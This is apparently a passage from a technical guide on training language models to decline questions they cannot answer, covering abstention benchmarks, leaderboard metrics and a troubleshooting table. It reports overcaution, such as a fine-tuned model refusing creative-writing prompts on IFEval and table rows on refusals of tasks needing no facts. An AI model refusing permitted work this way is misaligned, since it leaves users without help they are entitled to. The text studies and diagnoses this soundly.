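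The trained model should beat the baseline if gold answers have taught it to recognise some of the errors it repeats. The baseline misses these errors because ten identical wrong answers pass any agreement threshold. If the trained model only matches the baseline, training still saves money, since it needs one reply per question instead of ten. If it does worse, the developers would do better to keep the original model and pay for the extra samples.

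### Other subjects, formats and tasks

A test on new questions from the training source cannot show whether refusal has spread too far or not far enough. Developers should add questions on other subjects, reword some existing ones, and try multiple-choice and long-form versions. They should run all the tests with and without the instruction that allows refusal.

The trained model should also be tested on questions that come with documents, because a model that refuses sensibly when answering from memory may not do so when it has a search tool. Pan and colleagues tested five models on questions with and without passages. The average Refusal Index was 0.48 on Wikipedia questions without passages, 0.32 on sets that included passages with the answer removed, and 0.24 on sets that included passages that contradicted each other.

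The last check is whether the model refuses tasks where refusing makes no sense. Becker and colleagues ran their models on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about form. The model trained on edited answers scored 54.3%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The whole difference came from 30 refusals among the 541 prompts, mostly of requests for creative writing. The model also scored 2.3 points lower on GSM8K, but it refused none of those problems and lost the points through ordinary reasoning errors. An average score would not show which losses came from refusals, so developers should count refusals on each task.

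Mixing ordinary tasks into the training set may prevent such refusals. Li, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Know the Unknown*, first teach the model to recognise when it can't answer from a supplied text. They then use a second stage of training for a related purpose, to reinforce the model's ability to follow instructions.

### Questions that nobody can answer

It is hard to find out which real facts are missing from a model's training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, avoided the problem by writing questions that have no answer. Their test set, UnknownBench, has three parts, each with answerable questions for comparison:

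- NEC puts invented animals, foods, medicines and other things into question templates. It has 2,078 such questions, and about as many on real things.
- FalseQA has 4,730 questions, half of which assume something false about real things.
- RefuNQ takes real Google searches and replaces a random noun in each with an invented word.

In 2023, the best model, GPT-4, refused 65% of the unanswerable questions and 12% of the answerable ones. Llama 2 models without chat training refused about 7% of each.

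*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion, leave out a necessary detail, or are unclear about what the user wants. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark counts caveats and clarifying questions as abstention, so a model can reply well by asking for the weight. A small Llama model judges the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people had also marked.

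Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered, by 24% on average, the share of unanswerable questions that two models declined. They often invented the missing detail, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can internally register that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to decline it. The models in these tests are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

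A model can pass such tests without knowing which real facts it lacks. Invented words are unfamiliar to every model, so a model can pass NEC by refusing whenever it sees a strange name. The altered questions in RefuNQ often read like nonsense. To reject the false premise in "Why did St. Louis turn down the 1904 Olympics?", a model has to know that St. Louis hosted them. To notice the missing weight in the prednisone question, it has to read carefully. The right response to each of these questions is the same for every model, whereas the right response to "Who hosted the 1904 Olympics?" depends on what each model can recall.

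A model may not know the answers to the answerable questions in these sets. GPT-4 got only 54% of the answerable RefuNQ questions right, so some of the refusals that UnknownBench counts as mistakes were probably sensible.

Summary scores can also make a rise in refusals look like progress. On FalseQA, training on Becker and colleagues' edited answers raised the F1 score from 67.4% to 68.7%, but the published figures imply that refusals rose by 7.5 percentage points on unanswerable questions and by 11 points on answerable ones. The gain on NEC was more convincing because refusals rose more on unanswerable questions (about 22 points) than on answerable ones (about 15 points).

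### Current leading models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, is a large test of factual recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a refusal scores better than a wrong answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not right, including refusals and partial answers.

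Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and refused or only partly answered the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

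The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right. On the test's previous version, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

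Leading models have improved a great deal in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the previous version with 44, and LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a significant reduction in its hallucinations. The new version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. The test has no forced-answer pass, so its scores don't show how much of the progress came from relabelling, rewards or greater knowledge.

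Refusals now also count towards a prominent ranking. In its general index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. If the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model that gets 60% right and 5% wrong would raise its score by answering another question only if its chance of being right were above about 60%. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of incentive, although it applies to a small part of the index.

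### Symptoms and likely causes

Most faults have more than one possible cause, so the last column suggests a check to make before retraining.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses many questions that it gets right when forced | Cut-off too strict, or too many refusals in the training set | Lower the cut-off while keeping the share of refusals fixed, then do the reverse |
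| It rarely refuses, and wrong answers are as common as before | Cut-off too lenient, or gold answers as targets for unknown questions | Count the refusals in the training set, and look for targets the model never produced |
| It is equally accurate on answered and refused questions | Another model's labels, labels matched to the wrong questions, or too few samples | Sample the original model again and compare the labels |
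| Its forced answers are right but worded differently from the gold answers | A grader that rejects correct answers | Read 100 training questions on which every sample failed |
| It keeps giving the same wrong answer with confidence | Labels based on agreement, or a filter that removed confident errors | Look up the training targets for questions with ten identical wrong samples |
| It declines invented names but answers real questions it gets wrong | Refusal tied to strange words | Test real facts of similar obscurity, some known to the model and some not |
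| It refuses well on the training source and badly elsewhere | Narrow training questions, or a different mix of known and unknown ones | Measure the original model's accuracy on the new questions |
| Refusals disappear when the prompt changes | Every training prompt contained the same instruction | Test with the instruction removed and reworded |
| It refuses creative writing or other tasks that need no facts | No ordinary tasks in the training set | Count refusals on each task separately |
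| It gets fewer questions right even when forced | Too many passes over unfamiliar answers, or short targets that discourage reasoning | Test copies of the model saved earlier in training |
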